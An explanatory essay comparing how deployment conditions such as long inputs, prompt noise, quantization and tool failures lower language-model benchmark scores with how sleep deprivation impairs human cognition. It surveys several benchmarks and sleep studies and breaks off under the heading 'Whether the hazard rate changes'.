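# Do deployment conditions degrade AI capabilities the way fatigue degrades human cognition?

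## What it means for a model to perform worse under deployment conditions

A language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. Developers measure its skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Most benchmarks present each task alone in a short, tidy prompt. After release, users paste in long documents, include irrelevant material, run cheaper compressed versions, connect the model to software that breaks, and sometimes try to trick it. Scores tend to fall under these conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, calls this mismatch the "evaluation gap", meaning that results from before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system is afterwards.

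One task in *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate software, illustrates the problem. The model must collect final exam details from announcements on a course website and from email notifications, and link each exam to its course. The benchmark runs its tasks with about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens of surrounding material (a token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of one). With little surrounding material, the task is simple clerical work. In one failure shown in the paper, the model ignored the exam information in the emails and never consulted the page with the course identifiers.

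Did that model lack the skill, or did the conditions keep it from using a skill it had? Would conditions that make a model overlook emails also make it worse at arithmetic, the way a sleepless night seems to make a person worse at everything?

### The system and what can go wrong around it

A model's context is all the input it has when it produces the next token: the instruction, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use.

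An agent is a model that works in steps and acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. At each step it writes a tool call, a short structured request to fetch a page or run a command. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context for the next step.

Researchers compare all other conditions with a clean condition, which consists of a short prompt, a model at full numerical precision, working tools and no adversary. For tool use, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) specifies that this means well-formed user requests, tools that are easy to tell apart, stable tool descriptions, and tools that behave consistently.

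Five deployment conditions differ from the baseline. Long inputs give the model more text to process. Distractors are material in the context that is unnecessary for the task, and even a short prompt can contain them. Quantization changes the model itself by storing its weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and time but rounds the numbers. Tool failures change the model's surroundings. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), for example, reruns its tasks while randomly rejecting 10% or 30% of tool calls. Adversarial pressure comes from another party who wants the model to fail or to do something its user never asked for.

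These categories overlap. An error message from a broken tool enters the context as text, as does most of what an attacker writes, so both also change the input. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies noise by whether it comes from users or tools. To work out why a score fell, it helps more to know whether the input, the weights, the surroundings or the other party changed.

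### Capability and performance

A model's capability is what it can do under the best conditions anyone has found for it, and its performance is what it does under the conditions it is given. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with one student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. The paper argues that people who study language models watch for models that pass a test without the underlying ability, but overlook models that have the ability and fail.

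Some models do resemble the anxious student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot answer a false-belief test in the required format, yet may show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions. An earlier paper, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), had proposed measuring competence by the probabilities and performance by the prompted answers. That works for a sentence, but it is hard to see which probability would measure the competence of an agent that spends three hours repairing a program, and many companies do not expose the probabilities anyway. Defining competence as performance under the "best conditions anyone has found" is cruder but applies to any task. It gives only a lower bound, since somebody may find a better prompt tomorrow.

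The definition is harder to apply to a model with rounded weights. Suppose a model solves a problem from a clean prompt, fails when the problem is placed inside forty pages of meeting minutes, and succeeds again when the minutes are removed. Its weights never changed, so it had the capability throughout. If a copy of the model with rounded weights fails on the clean prompt, removing clutter can't restore its performance, because the prompt has none.

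*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) treats a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. A tester can apply this distinction by trying other prompts on the rounded copy, adding worked examples, and allowing more room for reasoning. If something restores the old score, the rounding had only made the skill harder to reach. If nothing does, the copy has probably lost the skill, though a failed search can't prove it.

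Whether this amounts to a loss of capability also depends on what counts as "the model". For someone who has the original weights, rounding is just another deployment condition, because they can switch back to full precision. Someone who has only the rounded file cannot switch back, since rounding discards information. For them, the rounded copy is the model, and its capability may well be lower.

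*The Master Key Hypothesis* also includes stability in its formal definition of a capability, which counts as present only if performance stays above a baseline and survives minor changes of wording. By that definition, a model that loses a skill when the prompt contains a typo never had the capability. This seems backwards for dangerous skills, because someone misusing the model needs only one prompt that works.

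### Measuring a drop

A drop is the clean score minus the score under a harder condition on the same tasks. Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of four-option questions right in the clean condition and 60% when the prompt is long. The drop is 20 percentage points. As a share of the clean score it is 20/80, or 25%. Neither figure allows for guessing, which earns 25% on four options with no skill at all. Measured from there, the model's margin shrank from 55 points to 35:

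(80 − 60) / (80 − 25) = 20/55 ≈ 36%

The 36% is the fall in the share of answers the model knows, assuming it guesses at random on the rest. With four options per question, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. A score of 80% then implies that it knows 73% of the answers, and a score of 60% implies 47%. On tasks with no options to pick from, guessing rarely succeeds, so the fall in this share is close to the 25% fall in the score.

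Score drops are smaller near the top and bottom of the scale for reasons unrelated to robustness. A loss of skill lowers the score only on questions the model could barely answer before. If every question is far too easy, a model can lose a lot of skill and still score 99% (a ceiling effect). A model that scores 27% on four-option questions can drop only two points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing (a floor effect).

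A model that scores low to begin with has little room to get worse. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight small open models 500 problems from each of three tests, with an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. They counted the problems on which at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Mistral-7B solved 9.0% of the hard mathematics problems as originally worded, so it could lose at most 9 points. It lost all of them, while rewording led it to solve another 37.6% of the problems. Across all 24 pairings of model and test, the excess of losses over gains rose almost linearly with the original score (a correlation of 0.98). Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models depend most on the wording they happen to get, but some of that is surely arithmetic, because a model with more right answers has more to lose.

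### How much of a drop is noise

Rewording a problem without changing its meaning also changes scores, so a drop under a harder condition means little unless it is larger than the change from rewording. In one problem from *The Wording Effect*, the task is to find the total thickness of four books. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, correctly answered 188 mm when given the original, an elaborately polite version, and a version addressed to an artist. When the problem was rewritten as a series of questions, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information.

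Estimates of the usual size of this effect differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), ten model configurations lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on a mathematics test when the questions were paraphrased; GPT-4.1 went from 94.0% to 89.7%. Thakur and colleagues report that Phi-4 scored 93.4% on grade-school mathematics but got only 38.2% of the problems right under every wording. The 38.2% figure is a worst case over many attempts. If each of 20 rewordings independently caused a model to miss 4% of the problems it had originally gotten right, it would get fewer than half of those problems right under all 20. For a test of long prompts or faulty tools that uses one wording, the right comparison is the loss of a few points from paraphrasing, not the worst case.

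Some of the variation comes from the scoring software. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, put the same science questions to Gemma-2 using twelve prompt templates. When software picked the model's answer by comparing the probabilities of the options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model read the response and judged whether it matched the correct answer, the standard deviation was half a point. Scoring can't explain all of the variation, because Thakur and colleagues also used a judge model and still saw answers flip. But they used a model to check that each rewording preserved the problem and did not measure how well it agreed with people, so a few of the rewordings may have changed the problem. A stable average can also hide individual answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

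A measured drop can also be due to chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question and the choice of questions. His worked example is HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 points, and two independent scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different at the usual 5% level. Comparing the scores question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Studies of drops can already compare scores question by question because they use the same questions in both conditions, but repeated runs cost money, and many studies skip them.

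### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of surface changes to prompts across more than 1,800 runs. The researchers altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests, covering general knowledge, science, logic, mathematics and common misconceptions, in four ways. Word-level noise means typos, missing small words, stray spaces and split or merged words. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanation. Paraphrasing has another model reword the question. A judge model checked 2,400 questions altered in the riskiest ways and found five in which the change had damaged information needed for the answer.

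The table gives the clean score of each model and, for each group, the average drop in points under the most harmful change.

| Model | Clean score (%) | Word-level noise | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
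| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Word-level noise lowered every model's score by a similar amount, between 6.5 and 9.4 points. But the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far more than most users would make. Paraphrasing had almost no effect except on GPT-5, which ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have successors.

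The headline figure in the abstract, a fall of up to about 21%, is the padding result for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell from 43.48% to 21.87% when quotation marks were put around the prompt. That drop of 21.6 percentage points is half of the score and the model's entire margin over chance, since guessing earns roughly 20 to 25% on tests like these. When the prompt also contained a few worked examples, the quotation marks lowered the score to 10.67%. A model that had only lost its knowledge would still guess right more often than that. Llama more likely stopped giving its answer in the required form, because the scoring software counted only a letter inside a marked answer field.

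Word-level noise also lowered Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%. Romanou and colleagues found that models copied the broken spacing into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", so the programs did not run, regardless of how good the reasoning behind them was.

A side experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 supports the same conclusion. It used the three most harmful kinds of word-level noise and excluded questions where the software could not extract an answer. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points, from 92.00% to 89.21%, and by 2.38 points when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Part of the difference from the table may arise because this experiment pooled all the questions, while the main results average over tests.

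Even drops of this size were enough for a single kind of change to alter the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also divided the variation in right and wrong answers between questions that a model consistently gets right or wrong and questions where it flips between the two as the prompt changes. Flipping accounted for roughly half of the variation for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because each version was run only once, so they include ordinary run-to-run randomness.

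Some changes improved performance. Llama 3.3 70B solved 53.8% of grade-school mathematics problems in the clean condition and 65.6% with augmented prompts. The clean prompt was evidently not the best for that model, so its clean score understated its capability by at least 11.8 points.

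## What fatigue does to human thinking

Fatigue is a decline in a person's ability or willingness to perform that follows earlier activity or long wakefulness and is reversed by rest. How tired people feel may not match how much their performance has declined. *Effects of sleep deprivation on performance* (1996), which pooled 19 studies, found that sleep loss affected mood more than it affected thinking or movement.

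Most of the evidence comes from sleep deprivation experiments, in which researchers keep volunteers awake for a night or more (total deprivation), or allow them only a few hours in bed for several nights (partial deprivation), and then test them. Another method is to give people a long task without restricting their sleep. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half hour. Holding, Ingre and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* that boredom and falling motivation may also contribute to such declines.

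A third method is to test whether mental effort on one task impairs performance on the next. In a 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues had hungry students resist chocolate and eat radishes instead. These students gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten the chocolate lasted about 19. Baumeister called the effect ego depletion because he theorized that self-control draws on a limited supply. The effect has replicated poorly. A joint attempt by 23 laboratories in 2016, with more than 2,000 people, found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, and another by 36 laboratories in 2021 found 0.06. Neither differed reliably from zero. Both used short tasks, so they do not rule out an effect from a full day of hard mental work, but the evidence on sleep is much stronger.

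### Conditions that resemble fatigue

Distraction, overload, stress and injury can also lower performance in people who are fully rested. Distraction ends when its source goes away. Overload occurs when a task demands more than a person can do at once. Stress is a reaction to threat or pressure that can set in within seconds, and some people perform better under it. An injury persists after rest and impairs whichever functions depend on the damaged tissue.

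Most deployment conditions for AI models resemble other causes of human error more than they resemble fatigue. Irrelevant text is a distraction, and a very long input resembles overload. Rounding a model's weights is closer to an injury, because pausing the model doesn't restore the lost digits. Deliberately misleading a model is like deceiving a person, which works even on people who are well rested.

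Fatigue can make the effects of the other conditions worse. Researchers at Michigan State University interrupted volunteers during a test of placekeeping, the ability to carry out a series of steps without skipping or repeating any. According to Physician's Weekly, volunteers made errors after 15% of interruptions in the evening. By the next morning, the rate was about 30% among the 77 who had stayed awake and about the same as before among the 61 who had slept. Kimberly Fenn, one of the researchers, told MSUToday (2018) that everyday distractions such as text messages are especially harmful to people short of sleep. It is less clear whether fatigue worsens the effects of overload. Chua, Fang and Gooley (2017), in *Effects of total sleep deprivation on divided attention performance*, note that most studies found that doing two tasks at once impaired performance equally in rested and sleep-deprived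 people.

### Thirty-six people, twelve days, twice

*Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* (Lo, Groeger and colleagues, 2012) reports the most useful single experiment for comparing mental functions. Thirty-six healthy adults, half of them men, with an average age of 28, each lived in a laboratory for two periods of 12 days. After two ordinary nights, they spent seven nights with 10 hours in bed in one period and 6 hours in the other. They slept 8.6 hours a night on the long schedule and 5.8 on the short one. They then stayed awake for about 40 hours, lying in bed in dim light with hourly nutrition drinks, before a 12-hour recovery sleep.

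Participants took a 40-minute set of tests five times a day, and every two hours during the long stretch awake. The tests included 52 measures across seven domains, among them sleepiness, sustained attention, working memory, and control of movement and timing. The main test of sustained attention was the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person watches a screen for ten minutes and clicks whenever a counter starts, at unpredictable intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. The test of working memory was the n-back task, in which letters appear one after another and the person decides whether each matches the one shown one, two or three places earlier. The three-back version requires constant updating and comparing, so Lo and colleagues used it to measure executive functions, the processes that direct other mental work toward a goal.

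Sleep loss impaired subjective alertness and sustained attention most, and working memory much less. After six short nights, the speed of the slowest tenth of responses on the vigilance task was 80% of baseline, compared with 93% after six long nights. Accuracy on the three-back task was 99% of baseline after the short nights and 100% after the long ones. After a night without sleep, the vigilance measure fell by about half, and three-back accuracy fell to about 91% of the previous day's level. Movement and timing were also less affected than sustained attention.

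These percentages exaggerate the contrast. The accuracy measure runs from 0 to 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A person who fell from 0.95 to about 0.86, or 91% of the starting score, would lose about a fifth of their margin over chance. The vigilance figure covers only the slowest responses, which Lo and colleagues chose because they are the most sensitive to sleep loss. But standardized effects give the same ranking. The short nights had a large effect on alertness, a medium effect on sustained attention and a small effect on working memory.

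The tests also differed in length and in how dull they were. Lo and colleagues suggest that performance drops more on a monotonous task because nothing in it holds a person's attention, whereas a demanding task helps to hold it. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Holding and colleagues gave 182 people two-minute tests on their phones and still found that a night without sleep impaired attention, arithmetic and memory.

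### Effects across many studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles on total sleep deprivation of up to 48 hours, with 1,533 participants. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the change in performance divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. In the table, a larger number means more harm.

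| Domain | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | 0.76 (lapses) | 0.73 |
| Working memory | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Complex attention | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Short-term memory, recall | 0.38 | not analyzed |
| Short-term memory, recognition | 0.38 | not analyzed |
| Processing speed | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Reasoning and established knowledge | 0.13 (not significant) | not analyzed |

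If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.76 moves an average person from the 50th percentile of rested people to about the 22nd, and a loss of 0.13 moves them to about the 45th. The reasoning figure comes from only 12 results, which Lim and Dinges acknowledge may be too few to detect a real effect. They also found that tests meant to measure the same function often gave quite different results, so the measured loss depends on the details of the test as well as the domain.

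Overall, performance fell more on simple tasks than on complex ones, but complexity does not explain the whole ranking. Working memory declined more than complex attention, a category that includes tests such as naming the ink color of a word that spells another color.

Long-term memory needs separate treatment because sleep helps store memories. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) reports one meta-analysis of sleep loss before learning and another of sleep loss after it. Losing a night's sleep before learning impaired later memory with an effect size of 0.62. Losing a night after learning had an average effect of 0.28, or 0.41 if the test came straight after the sleepless night and 0.18 if people first had at least one night of recovery sleep. Tiredness during the test can't account for that last figure, so some of the harm from sleep loss comes from missed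 maintenance rather than fatigue in the ordinary sense.

Both memory estimates are probably too high. Newbury and colleagues found signs that studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished, and adjusting for this lowered the estimated effect of sleep loss before learning from 0.62 to 0.46. The typical study of sleep loss after learning had only a 14% chance of detecting an effect of the average size.

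### Lapses and hidden effort

Sleepy people respond almost normally much of the time, but now and then they fail to respond for half a second or more. On the vigilance task, researchers count any response slower than 500 milliseconds as a lapse. Lo and colleagues found that sleep loss slowed the slowest tenth of responses far more than the fastest tenth, and Holding and colleagues found that each person's response times became more variable.

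An average response time hides the occasional long delays that fatigue causes. Suppose a rested person always responds in 250 milliseconds. After a night awake, nine responses in ten still take 250 milliseconds, but the tenth takes 1,000. The average rises to 325 milliseconds, which looks like a mild general slowing even though most responses have not changed. The distinction matters a great deal for drivers. Lim and Dinges note that closing one's eyes for four seconds is long enough to veer completely off a highway.

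Effort can also hide fatigue. The British psychologist Robert Hockey argued in the 1990s that tired people maintain their performance on the main task by trying harder, but feel more strain, neglect side tasks and switch to strategies that need less thought. Alternatively, they lower their standards and do the main task less well. On this theory, a person can be impaired even if their score on the main task is unchanged.

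The results of Lo and colleagues fit the theory fairly well. Working memory held up, but sleep loss had some of its largest effects on participants' ratings of the energy and effort their tasks required. *Executive functioning is preserved in healthy young adults under acute sleep restriction* cites brain scans that also fit the theory. After 35 hours awake, the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that supports planning and control, responded more strongly during verbal learning than after normal sleep. Stronger activity might also mean less efficient processing, so the scans do not prove compensation.

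Fatigue impairs some people much more than others. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction* (Mathew, Strayer and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that stable differences between people account for 58% of the variation in lapses during total sleep deprivation. Someone who copes badly with one sleepless night will probably cope badly with the next.

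### One failure or several

Does sleep loss damage one thing that everything else relies on, or several things separately? On the global account, sustained attention fails and drags other functions down with it, since nobody can reason about a question they have stopped attending to. The selective account gives executive functions a vulnerability of their own, usually because sleep loss affects the prefrontal cortex directly. *The Common Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Human Long-Term Memory*, a review from 2022, describes executive control as "especially susceptible". Basner and Dinges (2011), in *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss*, wrote that it "remains controversial" whether the impairment extends to every process that depends on attention. (Neither account is about the general factor in test scores, which describes how people differ from one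 another, not how one person changes.)

The dispute is hard to settle because every test needs attention, so both accounts predict a worse score on a planning test. Lo and colleagues write that no task is "process pure", and researchers have tried several ways around this problem.

One way to test whether executive functions are especially fragile is to raise the executive load while leaving the rest of the task alone. If they are, sleep loss should do more harm on the three-back task than on the one-back task, but Lo and colleagues found no such difference. Another way is to measure executive control as the difference in performance between two kinds of trial, which cancels out general slowing. Holding and colleagues did this with the Stroop color-naming test, comparing trials where the word and ink disagreed with trials where they matched. Sleep loss had no detectable effect on the difference.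 *Sleep deprivation effects on basic cognitive processes* cites work in which 24 hours awake made people less accurate on tasks that require switching between rules, but did not increase the extra time that a switch takes.

These results are evidence against the view that fatigue especially weakens executive functions, but they do not establish the global account, in which reduced attention impairs performance on every task. That account does not easily explain why vigilance fell by half while three-back accuracy fell by a tenth. The timing of the tests may explain part of the difference. In the n-back task, a new letter appeared only every 2.5 seconds, so a person could lapse for a second and still answer correctly, while the same lapse on the vigilance task would make the response too slow.

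Mathew and colleagues tested the global account more directly by asking whether people whose attention fails also get worse at other skills. Fifteen young men spent only five hours in bed on each of five nights. Those with few extra lapses of attention improved at a two-back task, as expected with practice, while those with many did not. The same was true of some measures of spatial judgment. But lapses did not predict who did worse on tests of object memory or processing speed. With only 15 people, the study gives modest support to the global account, and a shared cause could produce the same correlation without poor attention impairing the other skills.

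The best evidence for separate damage concerns flexibility. In *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation*, Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017) showed 49 adults pairs of letters. Participants clicked one button when X followed A and another button for every other pair. After 160 trials, the researchers told them that the target was now Y following B. People who had been awake for 31.5 hours responded correctly to the new target 85% of the time, compared with 95% for rested people. They had learned the new rule, but the old one still interfered: they treated the old target as if it still counted on 11% of its appearances, compared with 1% for rested people.

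A general lack of attention could cause some of those errors. To separate inattention from a loss of flexibility, Whitney and colleagues divided the 34 sleep-deprived participants into three groups by their variant of a dopamine receptor gene. One group showed no significant loss of flexibility after the rule change, though their vigilance declined like everyone else's. If that result is right, flexibility cannot depend on vigilance alone. But each group had only about a dozen people, and genetic findings from samples this small have often failed to replicate.

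The placekeeping study at Michigan State is further evidence, because participants' errors rose by more than their attentional state could explain. *Acute Sleep Restriction Has Differential Effects on Components of Attention* found that a single night with three hours in bed impaired vigilance, the filtering of irrelevant material and working memory, but not task switching. That pattern is hard to reconcile with either a uniform decline or damage to executive functions as a group. Most plausibly, fatigue causes a large loss of sustained attention, which impairs many other tasks to some degree, and smaller losses in particular kinds of control.

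### Five marks of fatigue

The human evidence suggests five signs to look for in a model: impairment builds up with work, rest restores performance, effort is withdrawn, performance becomes uneven, and some functions suffer more than others.

The most basic feature of fatigue is that it builds up. In the study by Lo and colleagues, the harm from short nights grew almost linearly over six days across all 52 measures. Performance depends on the body clock as well as hours awake. It was worst in the early morning and partly recovered the next day, though nobody had slept. The corresponding test for a model would keep the current task the same and vary only the amount of work before it. If a longer history also makes the input longer, the test can't separate fatigue from overload.

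An impairment counts as fatigue only if rest improves performance without any change to the task. Someone who does better once the radio is off was distracted, not tired. Recovery can be slow and incomplete. *Age-Related Decline in Controlled Retrieval* reports that a full night of sleep after deprivation may restore alertness while metabolism in the frontal lobes remains below normal.

People who withdraw effort when tired give up early, check less and choose easier methods. A good enough reason to try can restore some of the lost performance, which distinguishes withdrawn effort from inability. A model that writes shorter answers or skips steps late in a task would look similar, but it may have learned that habit in training, so a tester would need to check whether a plain instruction to be thorough removes it.

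When answers are scored only as right or wrong, more variable performance doesn't necessarily indicate lapses. The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of right answers, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% raises it from 0.16 to 0.24 even with no lapses. A better sign of lapses is that errors on questions of equal difficulty come in bouts, with normal performance in between.

Selective harm alone is the weakest sign of fatigue, because injuries also impair some abilities and spare others. The order in which abilities decline is more informative. In people, sustained attention declines first and reasoning holds up longest, at least over one or two nights without sleep. A model would match this order if it began to miss entries in a long, dull list while still solving hard problems.

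## Whether a model wears down during a long task

A language model's weights stay fixed during a long task, so the work doesn't change the model as it would a person. The model computes the probabilities for each new token from those weights and the context alone, so the thousandth step differs from the first only in the text that comes before it. A newly started copy of the model, given the full text of a long session, would do as badly as the old one. Clearing the context restores the model completely and immediately.

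A model therefore can't be tired in the strict sense, because a pause makes no difference while the text stays the same. But the record of a model's earlier work might still make it worse at the next step. An agent also changes its surroundings as it works, and if it deletes a file at step 40, a fresh context won't bring the file back. Any wear must lie in the text that has piled up or in the files and systems the agent has altered. (The sheer length of the text has effects of its own, whatever the text contains.)

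### The Fatigue Index

In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure wear, which they call "cognitive fatigue" and define by three signals computed as a model generates text.

The first signal, *A*, measures attention to the prompt. When a model produces a token, its attention weights set how much it draws on each earlier token. *A* is the share of attention in the last layer that goes to the first 64 tokens of the prompt. The second signal, *D*, is drift, the distance between the model's current internal state (a long list of numbers) and its state at the end of the prompt. The third, *E*, is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is near zero when one token has nearly all the probability.

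The Fatigue Index at token *t* is a weighted sum:

FI(*t*) = 0.40 × φ(*A*) + 0.35 × φ(*E*) + 0.25 × φ(*D*)

The function φ converts each signal into a penalty between 0 and 1. The attention penalty is 1 − *A*. The drift penalty grows with distance up to a cap. The entropy penalty is zero inside a "healthy band" from 3.8 to 5.0 and grows as entropy moves further outside it. Marwah and colleagues set the weights by judging which signal matters most, not by fitting them to data.

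Most of the tests used OPT-2.7B, a small open model, which generated 27,405 passages in response to questions from three datasets. The index rose sharply over the first five tokens and then more slowly toward about 0.94. Passages with a higher index tended to contain more repetition, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 on the three datasets (the abstract gives 0.94). On one dataset, a badly repetitive passage had a higher index than another passage about 98% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

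Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for a sharp rise over five tokens, which is about four words. The rise more likely comes from how the index is calculated. Attention shares add up to a fixed total, so the prompt's share tends to fall as soon as there is other text to attend to. Attention has the largest weight in the index, but when used alone to pick out repetitive passages, it did worse than a coin toss (31%). Entropy alone reached 95%, but repetitive text is predictable and so tends to have low entropy, an overlap that Marwah and colleagues acknowledge. The healthy band is also doubtful, because in a comparison of nine models, every model's average entropy was below it.

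The nine models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and no output was longer than 120 tokens, about a paragraph. Marwah and colleagues say that the index detects repetition but not factual errors or other departures from instructions, and they describe "fatigue" as an intentional analogy. Their results show that small models slide into repetition and that this can be detected as it happens, but the results are little help in predicting what a current model does eight hours into a programming job.

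### The chain rule

Long tasks would fail more often than short ones even if models never wore down at all. Suppose a task has *N* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task. If errors are independent, the chance of success is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*N*

A model that is right 99% of the time at every step completes only 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99^100), even though it is as accurate at the last step as at the first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s* as ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy per step. With 99% accuracy per step, the success rate falls to 50% at 69 steps, and with 99.9% accuracy it does so at 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer,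 though it would barely show on a test of single questions.

A fall in success on longer tasks is therefore evidence of wear only if it is steeper than the chain rule predicts. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report a steeper fall in *Beyond pass@1*. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and collected 23,392 attempts. Average success was 76.3% on tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on tasks of more than 2 hours.

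To compare these results with the chain rule, Khanal and colleagues assumed that tasks in the third group ("long") take about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. A model's predicted success rate on long tasks is then its success rate on the shortest tasks raised to the fourth power. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 22.2% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 33.0%. The table gives the same comparison for all ten models.

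| Model | Short tasks (%) | Predicted for long tasks (%) | Observed on long tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 74.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 31.1 | 37.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7 | 29.5 | 62.6 |
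| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 8.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the chain rule predicts, although several of the gaps are within the margin of error. On medium-length tasks, six models did worse than predicted. Overall, the data don't show success falling faster than it would if errors were independent.

They wouldn't show the opposite either, because the rule assumes that all tasks are equally hard. A model that scores 75% on short tasks might solve the same three quarters of them every time. In that case, longer tasks of the same kinds might not lower its score at all.

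Two other results from Khanal and colleagues suggest that the long tasks were simply harder. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of attempts on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. An agent that hasn't finished the first part has had little time to wear down. The decline also depended heavily on the kind of work. The share of each task completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, so human completion time can overstate how long a task is for a model. The researchers also cut off any attempt that used more than 120,000 tokens of input, which may have caused some of the failures on long tasks.

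Khanal and colleagues also report that two of the best models "melt down" most often on the longest tasks, in 19% of attempts for DeepSeek V3 and 13% for MiniMax M2.5. Their detector responds to variety in the tools an agent uses, so a meltdown may not resemble exhaustion. With their settings, the detector can only go off when at least four of five consecutive calls use different tools. An agent might do this because it is confused, or because it is reading a file, running a command, searching the web and writing up the result. The detector would miss an agent stuck repeating one call.

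### How long a task models can complete

The best-known measure of task length is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people, not how long the model runs. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

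The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though it may come from a few people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another.

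A longer horizon means that a model fails less often per hour of work. It doesn't show whether the model is more likely to fail in the tenth hour than in the first.

### Whether the hazard rate changes

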